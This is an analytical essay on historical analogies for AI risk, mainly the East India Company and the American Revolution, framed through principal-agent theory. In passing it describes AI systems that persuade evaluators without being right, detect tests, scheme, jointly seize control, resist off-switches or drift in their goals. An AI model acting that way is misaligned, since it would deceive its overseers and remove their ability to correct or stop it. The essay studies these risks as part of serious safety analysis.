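# Historical Analogies for AI Risk and Their Limits

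## What a historical analogy for AI risk claims

People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite episodes in which a person, a group or a state lost power over something it had created, hired or underrated. They infer that humanity could lose power over advanced AI in a similar way. Their examples include trading companies, rebellious colonies, conquistadors and palace guards. Other people cite history for reassurance, pointing out that societies have lived for centuries alongside firms and armies that no individual could overpower, and have mostly kept them under law. Critics of both camps would rather drop the comparisons and argue from how AI systems work.

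### The failures in question

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Developers train a modern system by adjusting it until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will do afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes two ways in which training goes wrong. First, the measure can be a poor stand-in for the goal. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, although its answers were no more often correct. Second, the system can learn the wrong lesson from a good measure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When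 they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

An agent that runs to the wrong corner of a game threatens nobody, because its makers can retrain it or turn it off. The more serious worry is loss of control, where people can no longer correct, limit or switch off a system that acts against their interests. Bengio and colleagues write that this requires a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

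Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems evade or resist oversight. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions until they are no longer in control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' judgement among the reasons people might do so. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety laboratory Apollo Research, searched for an agreed definition of loss of control and found none. They proposed degrees instead, running from deviations that people can contain fairly easily, through great but containable damage, to permanent catastrophe. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, disruption alone could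 make people lose control of their food supply, for example, without any AI system gaining control of it. The definition used affects which historical events look relevant. A palace coup resembles the active form, while a state that slowly stops needing its taxpayers resembles the passive one.

Superintelligence means an AI system much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on developing it, describes it as outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts working together. Such a system is more naturally compared to a company or an army than to a very clever person. Loss of control does not strictly require superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues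 think AI far below that level can already cause some loss of control. But most of the alarming precedents involve one party with a large advantage over another, and the people who cite them have superintelligence in mind as that advantage.

Nobody has built such a system, so nobody can observe how one behaves. Laboratory tests examine weaker systems in artificial settings. History at least contains real transfers of power between unequal parties, with known outcomes. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) catalogues such cases, starting from the complaint that warnings about something that has never existed are easy to dismiss as fearmongering.

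### The parts of an analogy

A ruler with a weak army hires mercenaries to guard his frontier. They fight well, so he gives them the fortresses and lets his own army shrink. Some years later they ask for double pay, and then for land. He wants to dismiss them, but he no longer has troops who could force them to leave.

The ruler and his mercenaries are the source case, the past episode that the argument starts from. The target case is the AI situation that someone applies it to. Here that might be the future that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. In that future, AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, do most trading and would fight any war. They also do most of the checking on other AI systems.

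The matched features are those the two cases share. In both, an employer delegates work it cannot do without to a party that has its own aims and whose conduct it sees only in part, and the employer gradually loses the ability to do the work itself. The inferred feature is that the employer can no longer get rid of the hired party, which happened in the source case and which the speaker expects in the target. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the basic logic: B leads to C, A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways, and therefore A leads to C. Nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding which similarities are relevant. If the ruler fell because plague killed his loyal regiments, his dependence on hired men may have had little to do with it, and even a long list of matched features would not support the inference.

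A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. If AI systems are compared to mercenaries, it doesn't matter that only mercenaries ride horses. It matters a good deal that mercenaries arrive with their goals already formed, whereas developers help shape what an AI system pursues. A ruler also cannot test a captain with a thousand staged mutinies before hiring him, while developers can do something close to that with an AI system. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

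Those differences mostly favour the human employer, but other differences can make the AI case worse than the mercenary one. A ruler knows roughly what soldiers want because he is human too. A company of mercenaries also cannot double its numbers overnight by copying itself, but software might if it gains access to enough computers.

Working through a source case can also reveal a feature of the target that is easy to miss. A soldier who mutinies alone will hang, but he may win if his whole company joins him. Christiano expects something similar of AI systems. While people are in charge, any system that misbehaves can expect other systems to stop it or report it. If enough systems come to expect that a takeover would succeed, joining in becomes the better strategy for each, which he compares to a human revolt or coup. Researchers can examine this claim about how the systems would respond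 to one another without settling whether AI is like a mercenary in general.

### Four uses of a precedent

The same story can be used to show that something is possible, estimate how likely it is, explain an idea or suggest a policy, but it needs different qualities for each use.

One true case can refute a general claim, such as the claim that hired help can never overthrow an employer because the employer controls the money. The events must have happened as told and must fall under the claim in dispute, but they need not be typical, and it doesn't matter that the speaker went looking for them. One reader of Miller's essay welcomed it for this purpose, as a ready answer to people who ask how an AI could actually take over. But a sceptic can accept that mercenaries have seized thrones and still deny that any AI system could. The argument then has to rely on the features that mercenaries and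 AI systems share.

Showing that an outcome is likely takes far more evidence than showing that it is possible. Ten mutinies by mercenary companies are alarming if rulers hired twelve companies, but much less so if they hired two thousand, and a list of the mutinies doesn't show how many were hired. Estimating likelihood requires a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all cases of a given kind. That in turn requires a reference class, the set of past cases that somebody has chosen as comparable, and this set has to include the companies that took their pay and went home. Miller's chapter on hired power has ten cases, from Rome's Praetorian Guard to IBM's dealings with Microsoft, and in every one the hired party turned on its employer or outgrew it. These cases are reasonable evidence that such outcomes are possible, but they can't be used to estimate a rate. *Analyzing the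 Historical Rate of Catastrophes* warns more generally that most stories used for forecasting are far too specific to be probable, and that they assume short, simple chains of causes when real events have many.

Using an analogy to explain an idea requires the least historical accuracy. The story of the mercenaries could be fictional, as long as the listener can follow it and its structure matches the idea the speaker wants to convey. But mercenaries also suggest greed, resentment and betrayal, so a listener may conclude that an AI system must hate people or want to rule before it can be dangerous. The definition of alignment failure requires neither, and the agent in the coin experiment had no ill will toward anyone.

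To support a policy by analogy, a speaker needs a remedy that worked in the source case for a reason that also applies to the target. The *Analogy Bank* argues that cigarettes may do more harm than good and governments regulate them, so if AI may do more harm than good, governments should regulate it too. That supports some sort of regulation but gives little reason to prefer one sort over another, since health warnings and age limits work on buyers, and much of the worry about AI concerns the product. The ruler's story has the same problem. "Pay the troops on time" is sound advice about mercenaries but has no obvious meaning for an AI system, which isn't paid. "Keep enough loyal soldiers to do without them" carries over fairly well, as a case for keeping people able to do essential work themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI and describes cases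 in which the choice of analogy materially influenced internet policy.

Much of the disagreement over analogies comes from confusing these uses. A speaker offers the mercenaries as an illustration, the audience takes them as a forecast, and a critic attacks a forecast the speaker would not defend.

### Principals and agents

The trouble between the ruler and his captain is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent with its own interests and information. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in the textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, explain why delegation goes wrong only when the two have conflicting objectives and the principal lacks information that the agent has. If the captain wants plunder and the ruler wants a quiet frontier, but the ruler can see everything the captain knows and does, a contract can prescribe each move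 and punish any departure from it. If the ruler sees very little but the captain shares his goals exactly, they only have to coordinate by getting the right messages to the right people.

The ruler may be unable to see what the captain does. When the captain reports that the raiders got away, the ruler cannot tell whether the captain was unlucky or idle. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. The ruler may also not know something the captain knew before he signed, such as how cheaply he could hold the pass. This is hidden knowledge, or adverse selection, and it lets the captain charge as if the job were harder than it is.

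The parallel with AI is close enough that several researchers have taken it up. In an alignment failure, an AI system's objectives conflict with those of the people it works for, and those people lack information because it is hard to see why a trained system does what it does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue goals of their own, and argues that economists had already defined some of the behaviour that AI researchers have recently named. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on the study of contracts that leave gaps. No employer can write down what to do in every circumstance, and a developer who sets a system's goal has much the same problem.

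In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Christiano's fears do not fit the large literature on agency failures. Economists measure the principal's loss in "agency rents", roughly the surplus that an agent can keep because the principal cannot watch it perfectly. Hanson thinks that anyone who expects these losses to reach the scale of an apocalypse should explain why AI would be so different. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put the objection to Christiano. He replied that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, and that the main loss comes later, when AI systems use the wealth and influence they have gathered to shape the future at people's expense. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature neither contradicts this nor gives it much support, since it studies how much surplus an agent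 can keep, not what the agent then does with it.

This seems right, and it shows where historical cases can add to economic theory. Laffont and Martimort assume a court that can enforce the contract and penalise a breach, but no court can do that to a mercenary company that holds the capital. Carlier and Davidson consider the assumption plausible where AI systems are about as smart as people, and they expect people to stop using AI systems that they cannot hold to a contract. The ruler in the story would also have liked to stop using the mercenaries, but could not. The theory accounts for a captain who pads his expenses, but we have to look at historical cases to learn how often captains go on to seize power and what lets them do it.

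### The recurring episodes

Each of the episodes that recur in the debate casts somebody as humanity and somebody, or something, as AI.

| Episode | Stands for humanity | Stands for AI | Failure that people cite it to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | The British state; Indian rulers | The Company | A body with a narrow commercial purpose ends up governing |
| American Revolution | Britain | The colonies | A creation grows strong and rejects its maker's authority |
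| Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru | The Aztec and Inca empires | Small Spanish forces | A small party with a few advantages takes over a far larger society |
| Palace guards and slave soldiers | The rulers they served | The armed servants | Protectors come to decide who rules |
| Modern corporations | States and citizens | Large firms | Organisations more capable than any person escape public control |
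| New media | Audiences | Television and other media | People come to want things they would once have rejected |
| Oil wealth | Citizens | Oil revenue | A government that no longer needs its people stops serving them |
| Nuclear weapons | States and their publics | The weapons | Rivals race to build what endangers them all |

Oil and warheads have no goals, so neither can illustrate a disobedient agent. Oil wealth is used to illustrate the passive form of loss of control, and nuclear weapons are cited mainly in discussions of policy. Even when the party that represents AI does have goals, someone must choose who represents humanity, and that choice can change the lesson. If the East India Company represents AI, humanity could be the Indian rulers who lost territory to it, or the British state, which had chartered the company and eventually took over that territory.

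## The East India Company: a firm that came to govern

The analogy's lesson depends heavily on whether the British state or the Indian rulers stand for humanity, because their dealings with the Company ended differently. The state lent the Company some of its powers, supervised it badly for a long time, and took all those powers back in 1858. The rulers of Bengal lost their government to the Company in under ten years and gained nothing when Britain recovered control.

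### From pepper to taxes

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the Company on 31 December 1600, and its merchants set out in four small ships to buy pepper. The charter gave them a monopoly of English trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan. Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, explains that such monopolies suited the monarch, who got customs revenue, emergency loans and some help with governing abroad. The monarch could also cancel the privileges at two years' notice. For the first half-century the Crown dominated the Company. James I and Charles I both licensed rival traders, and in 1641 Charles took its stock of pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan. The Company never recovered about half of the money.

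The East India Company acquired the powers of a government gradually. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces these powers through the Company's charters and the records of 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders. From the beginning the Company could make laws and punish offenders, as long as its laws did not conflict with England's. By 1661 it could raise its own troops, and by 1677 it held Bombay and could mint money. In 1689 the directors told their council in Bombay that revenue deserved as much attention as trade, because revenue "must make us a nation in India".

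They had to wait about seventy years, because the Mughal emperors were far stronger than the Company, which traded with their permission and treated them with formal deference. The Company set up a post at Calcutta, in Bengal, in 1690 and obtained a trading licence from the emperor in 1717. A decade later, Bengal's exports made up 70 percent of the Company's trade. According to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, its soldiers were at first only a few guards at its trading stations. The Company began to recruit more in the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India and the Mughal Empire was breaking up.

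In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company official turned commander, recaptured it in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey that June, helped by Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, who had betrayed him. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab in return. Robins suggests in *The Corporation That Changed the World* that we think of Plassey as the Company's most successful business deal, since it brought in £2.5 million for the firm and £234,000 for Clive himself. In 1764 about 7,000 Company troops beat an army of nearly 40,000 at Buxar. The next year the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

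Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company now had twenty million subjects, an income of five to six million pounds a year and an army of fifty thousand. He had helped stoke speculation in its shares, so he had reason to exaggerate. Robins puts the population at more than ten million, while other estimates for Bengal around 1770 go as high as thirty million. The figures for the army are closer together. The historian William Dalrymple gives about 200,000 men by 1803, roughly twice the size of the British Army, in a *New York Times* essay of August 2026 that DT Next reprinted as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. The National Army Museum gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century. The officers were British and the great majority of the soldiers were Indian. By the mid-1850s the Company governed two thirds of the subcontinent.

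### Two layers of delegation

The East India Company had two nested principal-agent problems. The Crown, and later Parliament, delegated powers to the Company. The directors in London then delegated the use of those powers to employees in India, whom they called servants.

The directors could see very little of what their employees did. A letter took about five months to reach India, so a question and its answer took about ten. Srivastava points out that a major war could start and finish in that time. The directors' information also came from the people they were trying to check. Erikson and Bearman (2006) note in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* that years could pass before the Company punished anyone for misconduct.

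Meanwhile the servants traded for themselves. The Company made them swear oaths and post bonds promising not to, with little effect. Edward Barlow, a ship's officer who later became a private trader, described these promises in 1682 and left it to people's consciences to judge how well they had kept them. The directors then tried to appease ships' officers by giving them a generous share of the hold for their own goods on voyages between Asian ports, which gave captains a reason to linger in the East when they should have been sailing home. Fees for late ships may have consumed as much as 36 percent of the profits in a sailing season. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that private trade combined with the threat of dismissal held servants to their contracts, and that salaries and bonds did almost nothing. A servant who lost his post presumably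 also lost the Company resources that made his own trade profitable.

Erikson and Bearman reconstructed the routes of more than 4,500 voyages and found that the wandering captains had joined separate Asian markets into one network, which benefited the Company in the long run. The English directors had not planned this, and they kept trying to stop the delays. The Dutch company kept tighter control through a single headquarters at Batavia, and it stagnated. An agent's disobedience can therefore leave the principal richer and still do great harm to others. Erikson and Bearman mention a standard account of British expansion in which private traders dodging local taxes dragged the Company into Indian politics, and it could not get out again.

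Parliament also supervised the directors badly, even though they were only a few miles away. It had a stake in the Company's success. Customs duties on Company imports at one time supplied a tenth of the exchequer's revenue. In 1744 the Company lent the government £1 million at 3 percent to help pay for a war, in return for an extension of its monopoly to at least 1780. In 1767 it agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year, which bought off a parliamentary claim to the revenues of Bengal. The Company also paid for the army that kept the French out of India.

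Many members of Parliament had a more personal stake. Bogart reports that 57 of them, a tenth of the House of Commons, represented the Company's interests in 1784, and that the number had reached 101 by 1805. Dalrymple writes that around 40 percent of members held its shares, which is compatible with Bogart's count because a member could own shares without representing the Company. He also writes that about one member in twenty sat on its board, but that can't have been true at any one time, because it would mean about 28 members on a board of 24. Bogart finds between four and nine directors in the Commons at any time between 1722 and 1747. In 1783, when Charles James Fox proposed a bill to increase government control of the Company, directors and shareholders allied with the king to defeat it in the House of Lords, which helped to bring down the government.

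The grant of 1765 gave the Company a further defence against politicians who wanted Bengal's tax revenue. On paper, the Company collected the taxes as an officer of the Mughal emperor, so those politicians had to explain how the Crown could own something it had never granted. The directors had seen the value of this long before, and had told their staff to obtain Mughal permissions in the name of the Company rather than the English nation. An agent with two principals can cite the authority of each against the other, and in this case the emperor was too weak to object.

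### Famine, rescue and recovery

Drought in Bengal turned into famine in 1770. According to Robins, Company executives profited from the rising price of grain. Dalrymple says the Company's negligence made the famine worse, and he estimates that the famine killed perhaps a fifth of the province's people. The size of the population is uncertain, so that could mean two million deaths or six million.

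British pamphlets and plays attacked the Company's conduct, but it was the Company's finances that forced Parliament to act. The Company was in difficulty mainly because of the cost of its wars in India, and partly because of the annual payment it owed the state. In June 1772 a London banker who had speculated in Company stock fled his creditors, and a financial crisis spread through Britain and into Europe. By autumn the directors were asking for a rescue. Parliament could hardly refuse, because public credit depended partly on Company stock. In 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million, which the Company repaid by 1777. It also let the Company ship tea directly to America, which led to the Boston Tea Party.

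In return for the loan, the Company had to accept the Regulating Act of 1773, which put a governor-general, Warren Hastings, over its territories. The directors objected that Parliament was infringing their "sacred rights", and Lord North, the prime minister, chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal. Srivastava sees a change in the directors' language around this time. In 1698 they had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", all of which others had given them. In the 1770s they spoke only of rights, as if the Company's authority no longer depended entirely on Crown or Parliament.

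The case of Hastings shows how little a formal power of dismissal could achieve. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove him for unlawfully imprisoning an Indian ruler. The directors agreed in August. By October his war against the Marathas, a confederacy in western and central India, was going better, and they changed their minds, saying it would be improper to remove him at so critical a time. He stayed until he resigned in 1785. The politician Edmund Burke then led his impeachment, and the trial, which ran from 1788 to 1795, ended in acquittal.

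By then Parliament had passed a stronger law, Pitt's India Act of 1784, which set up a board of six commissioners to control the Company's government of India alongside the directors. The British government was meant to have the final say. The Act also forbade schemes of conquest, but the Company went on to defeat Mysore in 1799, the Marathas in 1818 and the Sikhs in 1849. Either the ban failed or the ministers who now supervised the Company wanted the conquests too, and there is probably some truth in both. Most of the conquering came after 1784, which matters to anyone who cites that year as the point when the state regained control.

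Parliament ended the Company's trade before it took away its territory. The monopoly came up for renewal every ten or twenty years, which gave its opponents regular chances to attack it. They failed in 1793, because war with France was coming and the government needed the Company's help to defend India. In 1813 they ended the monopoly on trade with India. Bogart gives several reasons for the difference. Manufacturers in the north of England had become too important to ignore, and they and their allies sent 130 petitions. Customs duties on Indian goods had become a smaller part of the state's income. Chance also played a part. In May 1812 an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, whose government had close ties to the Company. In the Parliament elected that autumn, 28 percent of Company members supported the government, down from 57 percent in April. The monopoly on trade with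 China, which still produced large duties on tea, lasted until 1833. After that the Company stopped trading and administered India on behalf of the Crown, while still paying its shareholders a dividend.

In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army rose against their British officers, and Indian rulers and thousands of civilians joined them. The British put down the rebellion in a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories, army and powers to the Crown. An Act passed in 1873 dissolved the Company on 1 June 1874, and its shareholders received government bonds.

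### Whom the ending comforts

Dalrymple draws the encouraging lesson that "states can master corporations," but by his count it took 85 years and three interventions by Parliament, along with a famine, a bankruptcy and the bloodiest colonial uprising of the century. He also says India's economic exploitation continued much as before. The Crown took over the army and tax system the Company had built and ran them for Britain's benefit.

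So the ending is reassuring only for people in the position of the British state. The state had courts and a navy that the Company did not control, and the directors and shareholders lived under its laws. It had also written the Company's charter and could decline to renew it. The nawabs had none of these advantages, and once Mir Jafar owed his throne to the Company, Bengal had no institution left that could hold the Company to account. Its best hope would have been mercy from the British government, which mostly wanted a share of the revenue.

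People today are in something like Parliament's position toward AI systems, because they decide which systems to build and can still switch them off. The worry about loss of control is that they could end up in Bengal's position. Bengal's rulers went from licensing the Company as a foreign trader to depending on it in less than fifty years.

### AI systems and AI companies

Writers apply the case to AI in two easily confused ways. Miller, in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, applies it to AI systems. He describes the Company as an actor that began with narrow commercial goals and drifted into government as its leverage grew, and he calls this a natural template for AI systems that people bring in to manage logistics, trade or finance. He argues that if such systems come to run the flows of information and resources that a society depends on, control could pass to whatever objective they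 are really pursuing, without a dramatic coup.

The sequence fits, but "drift" is not quite the right word, because the directors had wanted territorial revenue since the 1680s and their charters already allowed them to raise troops. The eighteenth century mainly changed the strength of the opposition. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the Company had the propensity in 1689 and gained the capability and opportunity some seventy years later. That arguably makes the precedent more worrying, because the Company's decades of deference gave the Mughals little evidence of how it would behave once they were weak. Developers who judge an AI system by its conduct while they can still easily stop it may be making a similar mistake.

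Other features of the case weaken Miller's comparison. Edward Thurlow, who presided over Hastings's trial, complained that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned", but the Company was made of people whom Parliament could pursue individually. Clive and Hastings each brought a fortune home, and Parliament investigated Clive and put Hastings on trial. Neither lost his case, but a man who hoped to retire to an English estate still had a strong reason not to declare himself king of Bengal. An AI system would have no such reason. The Company's people also worked against one another. Conquest made its officers rich and left the firm insolvent within seven years of the *diwani*, so it is a poor example of an organisation pursuing a single goal. Many copies of one AI system might cooperate far better than the Company's servants did, in which case the danger would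 be greater than the Company's history suggests.

The Company also needed the state's protection. The Crown lent it regiments, its ships sailed in seas that the French navy contested, and in 1773 it could not pay its debts without a public loan. AI systems also depend on people, for electricity, chips and repairs. That dependence provides some safety for now, but it would disappear in the future that Christiano describes, in which AI systems run the factories and data centres themselves. Parliament could abolish the Company because it was a legal entity, whose shares and contracts had force only as long as courts upheld them. A computer program would keep running after a legislature withdrew recognition from it, until somebody found the machines and turned them off.

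Bogart cites a count of 28 English companies chartered for foreign trade between 1555 and 1640, most with a regional monopoly. None except the East India Company conquered anything like India. Miller's case therefore shows that a commercial agent can end up governing when its principals profit from its growth and its neighbours are collapsing, but it gives little idea of how often this happens.

Dalrymple's claim is about the companies that build AI, and about large technology firms generally. He thinks they are taking on the attributes of states, as the Company did, and that they can bend their own country's politics as well as exploit others. Several writers make related arguments:

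- The political scientist Allison Stanger, whose argument the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises, sees technology firms repeating colonisation at greater speed, and warns of permanent subordination to "unelected digital sovereigns".
- Caplan and Mateen, in *Global health suffers when corporate AI sovereigns reign*, stress that the Crown and the Company both did well out of their relationship for more than a century before the Company began to work against the Crown's objectives.
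- Kingston (2025), writing in *UnHerd*, is concerned with dependence on foreign firms. He compares British lawyers and accountants to the weavers of Bengal, who lost their bargaining power when the Company drove out rival buyers, and later lost their livelihoods to British machines.

Dalrymple puts the United States in Britain's place, as a state that could still rein in its own companies if it had the political will. Kingston instead puts modern Britain in Bengal's place, facing a foreign company backed by a foreign government. Both can be right, and if they are, American success in controlling these firms would not necessarily help other countries.

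Most of the objections to Miller don't apply to this version of the analogy, because AI companies are also made of people, rely on a state's protection and exist by law. But it has other weaknesses. No AI company has a territory to tax or an army of its own, as Dalrymple concedes, though he points to the firms' growing military role. Regulators today also don't have to wait ten months for a reply. The comparison holds up best for the politics in London, where legislators had a financial interest in the Company and the treasury could not afford to let it fail.

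The two claims also call for different remedies. If the danger comes from a company's power, a government can do roughly what Parliament did and attach conditions to a rescue, refuse to renew a privilege or take over the business. If the danger comes from an AI system that pursues something its makers did not intend, nationalising the company only changes who owns the system.

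## The American Revolution: colonies that broke from their ruler

Parliament eventually took back the East India Company's powers, but it never recovered the thirteen North American colonies that declared independence in 1776. Their history is easily told as a story about a creator losing control of its creation. The Crown chartered the settlements, supervised them loosely for more than a century and profited from their trade as they grew. In the 1760s ministers in London tried to tighten control, but by 1781 both law and war had failed.

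In the AI version, a developer builds systems, checks only some of what they do, and earns more from them as they become more capable. Later, perhaps after a bad incident, the developer or a government tries to restrict them but no longer can.

Writers on AI invoke the American Revolution much less often than the Company or the conquistadors. Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* has a chapter on creations that drift from their founders' purposes, including Harvard College and the Franciscan order, but it omits the Revolution. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes its precedent for sudden loss of control from Chile, where the army overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. The American colonies' break with Britain was much slower. Eleven years passed between the Stamp Act and the Declaration of Independence, and for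 most of that time either side could have backed down.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein provides the most useful part of the theory, explaining why a declining power and a rising one may fail to keep the peace even when both would prefer it. He doesn't discuss the colonies, so applying his argument to them is an inference, as is the comparison above between colonies and AI systems.

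### Growth, neglect and taxes

The thirteen colonies had about 250,000 people in 1700, 1.2 million in 1750 and 2.5 million by 1775, according to the US Census Bureau's historical estimates. Roughly a fifth of them were enslaved. Over the same period England's population rose from about five million to just under seven million. The colonies' population therefore grew from a twentieth of England's to more than a third.

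The British government had never supervised its American colonies closely. The Navigation Acts, trade laws dating from 1651, required colonists to ship certain goods only within the empire and to buy most European goods through England. In 1733 Parliament added a duty of sixpence a gallon on molasses from foreign islands, which New England's distillers needed for rum. Merchants smuggled the molasses or bribed customs officers to accept a fraction of the duty. When George Grenville became prime minister in 1763, the American customs service cost about £8,000 a year and collected about £2,000. His predecessors had put up with this because the trade was making Britain rich anyway. Edmund Burke told the Commons in 1775 that the colonies had flourished through "a wise and salutary neglect".

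Neglect also gave the colonists time to build their own institutions. Their elected assemblies voted taxes and in most colonies paid the governor's salary. According to Responsible Statecraft's *We became the late 18th Century British. What now?*, the colonists still acknowledged a "due subordination" to Parliament in 1765, but the longer they argued, the more they felt that their assemblies had always been Parliament's equals. The Company's directors had made a similar shift when they stopped mentioning who had granted their rights.

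In 1763 Britain won a long war against France and gained Canada. The war had raised the national debt from about £75 million to more than £120 million, and ministers planned to keep some 10,000 soldiers in America. They thought the colonists should be grateful to Britain and help pay these costs, but the colonists thought Britain should be grateful to them because their trade had made it powerful.

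Grenville halved the molasses duty in 1764 but began to enforce it, using courts that sat without juries. The Stamp Act of 1765 taxed newspapers, legal papers and playing cards. After riots and a boycott, Parliament repealed it in 1766 and, on the same day, passed an act declaring that it could make laws for the colonies "in all cases whatsoever". Parliament imposed new duties in 1767 and in 1770 repealed all of them except the one on tea.

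The Tea Act of 1773, part of the effort to rescue the Company's finances, let the Company sell tea in America through its own agents. This made legal tea cheaper than smuggled tea, even with the duty of threepence a pound. Many colonists saw the low price as a trick to make them accept the tax, and local merchants resented the competition. In December a crowd in Boston threw 342 chests of tea into the harbour. Parliament responded in 1774 with the Coercive Acts, which closed the port and rewrote the charter of Massachusetts. Ministers hoped to isolate Massachusetts from its neighbours, but twelve colonies sent delegates to a joint congress that autumn. Fighting began in April 1775.

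### Loyalty and protection

Before 1763 the colonists had a strong practical reason to stay in the empire, because French forces and their Native allies threatened the frontier and only Britain could defeat France. Britain's victory removed that reason. Responsible Statecraft points out that the victory made independence much less dangerous to pursue, and contrasts the colonists with America's present allies, who still fear Russia, Iran or China and have so far stayed close to the United States.

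The colonists' loyalty outlasted their need for British soldiers. New Yorkers put up a gilded statue of George III in 1770, seven years after the French threat had gone. In July 1776 they pulled it down, and patriots melted its lead into musket balls. The end of the French threat made rebellion feasible, but it took a decade of quarrels over taxes and authority to make people want it. Some colonists turned the link between protection and loyalty into a legal argument. James Wilson, a lawyer who later signed the Declaration, wrote in a 1774 pamphlet that subjects owed the king obedience because he protected them, and owed him none without that protection. At the end of 1775 Parliament banned trade with the colonies and allowed the navy to seize their ships. The Declaration then complained that the king had put the colonists "out of his Protection".

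Much research on alignment failure looks for systems that hide their aims, but few colonists in 1763 were hiding anything. An official who could have read their minds would have found affection for the king and pride in the victory. Their goals changed later, as their situation did. Reason's *The American Revolution was fought with muskets and ink* (2026) cites John Adams's view that the war followed from a revolution in people's minds. Adams dated that revolution to the years between 1760 and 1775. The AI equivalent would be value drift, a gradual change in the goals a system acts on. A developer who tested a system thoroughly and honestly at the start could still miss it by assuming that the result would hold.

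### Promises neither side could keep

Goldstein begins by asking why Britain and the colonies fought, when war was expensive for both and a deal on taxes might have left both better off. He uses a standard model in which two parties dispute a pot of resources worth 1, and fighting destroys a share *d* of it. A party with probability *p* of winning can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war, and its opponent can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful division always gives the parties an extra *d* to share.

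Suppose the weaker party has a 30 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot. By fighting, the weaker party expects to get 24 percent of the original pot and the stronger expects 56 percent. Any deal that gives the weaker party between 24 and 44 percent is better than war for both.

But suppose the weaker party is growing, and in twenty years will have a 60 percent chance of winning. It will then expect 48 percent from a war, more than it could get from any deal in the present range. Whatever it promises today, it will have good reason to demand better terms later. Knowing this, the stronger party may decide to fight while it still has the advantage.

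The colonies' population was doubling about every 25 years, so they fit the role of the growing party well. Even a colonist who sincerely accepted a modest tax in 1765 could not bind a population twice as large in 1790. Britain could not reliably bind itself either, because Parliament claimed unlimited authority and could undo whatever an earlier Parliament had conceded. The colonists had watched it repeal one set of taxes in 1766 and pass another the next year. In 1778 it finally renounced the right to tax the colonies for revenue and sent commissioners to offer nearly everything short of independence. By then the colonists had an alliance with France, and Congress turned the offer down.

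In *Why Not Taxation and Representation?* (2016), the economists Sebastian Galiani and Gustavo Torrens ask why Britain didn't give the colonists seats in Parliament in return for taxes. They argue that the landed gentry who controlled Parliament were less afraid of losing a war against the colonies than of losing power at home by admitting them. The gentry feared that American members would side with the British opposition and press for democratic reform, and the Americans had no way to guarantee that they wouldn't.

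Some concessions are hard to make because they shift the balance of power. Colonists believed that by paying the threepence duty on tea they would concede Parliament's right to tax them, and ministers believed they would surrender that right by repealing it. Goldstein expects the same difficulty with off-switches for AI systems. A system that accepts an off-switch is weaker in every later dispute, and so are people who give one up, which leaves no obvious compromise.

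Goldstein also expects wars to start because the two sides disagree about who would win. British ministers misjudged this, thinking the colonies were too provincial and divided to act together. The Earl of Sandwich, who ran the navy, told the House of Lords in 1775 that the number of colonists didn't matter because they were "raw, undisciplined, cowardly men". Goldstein thinks people could be similarly overconfident about AI, partly because test scores are a poor guide to how a conflict would go.

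He says his model applies only to systems with roughly human-level power, for which war would be a gamble. A superintelligence might have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants, and then the American case would be of little use.

### What observers saw coming

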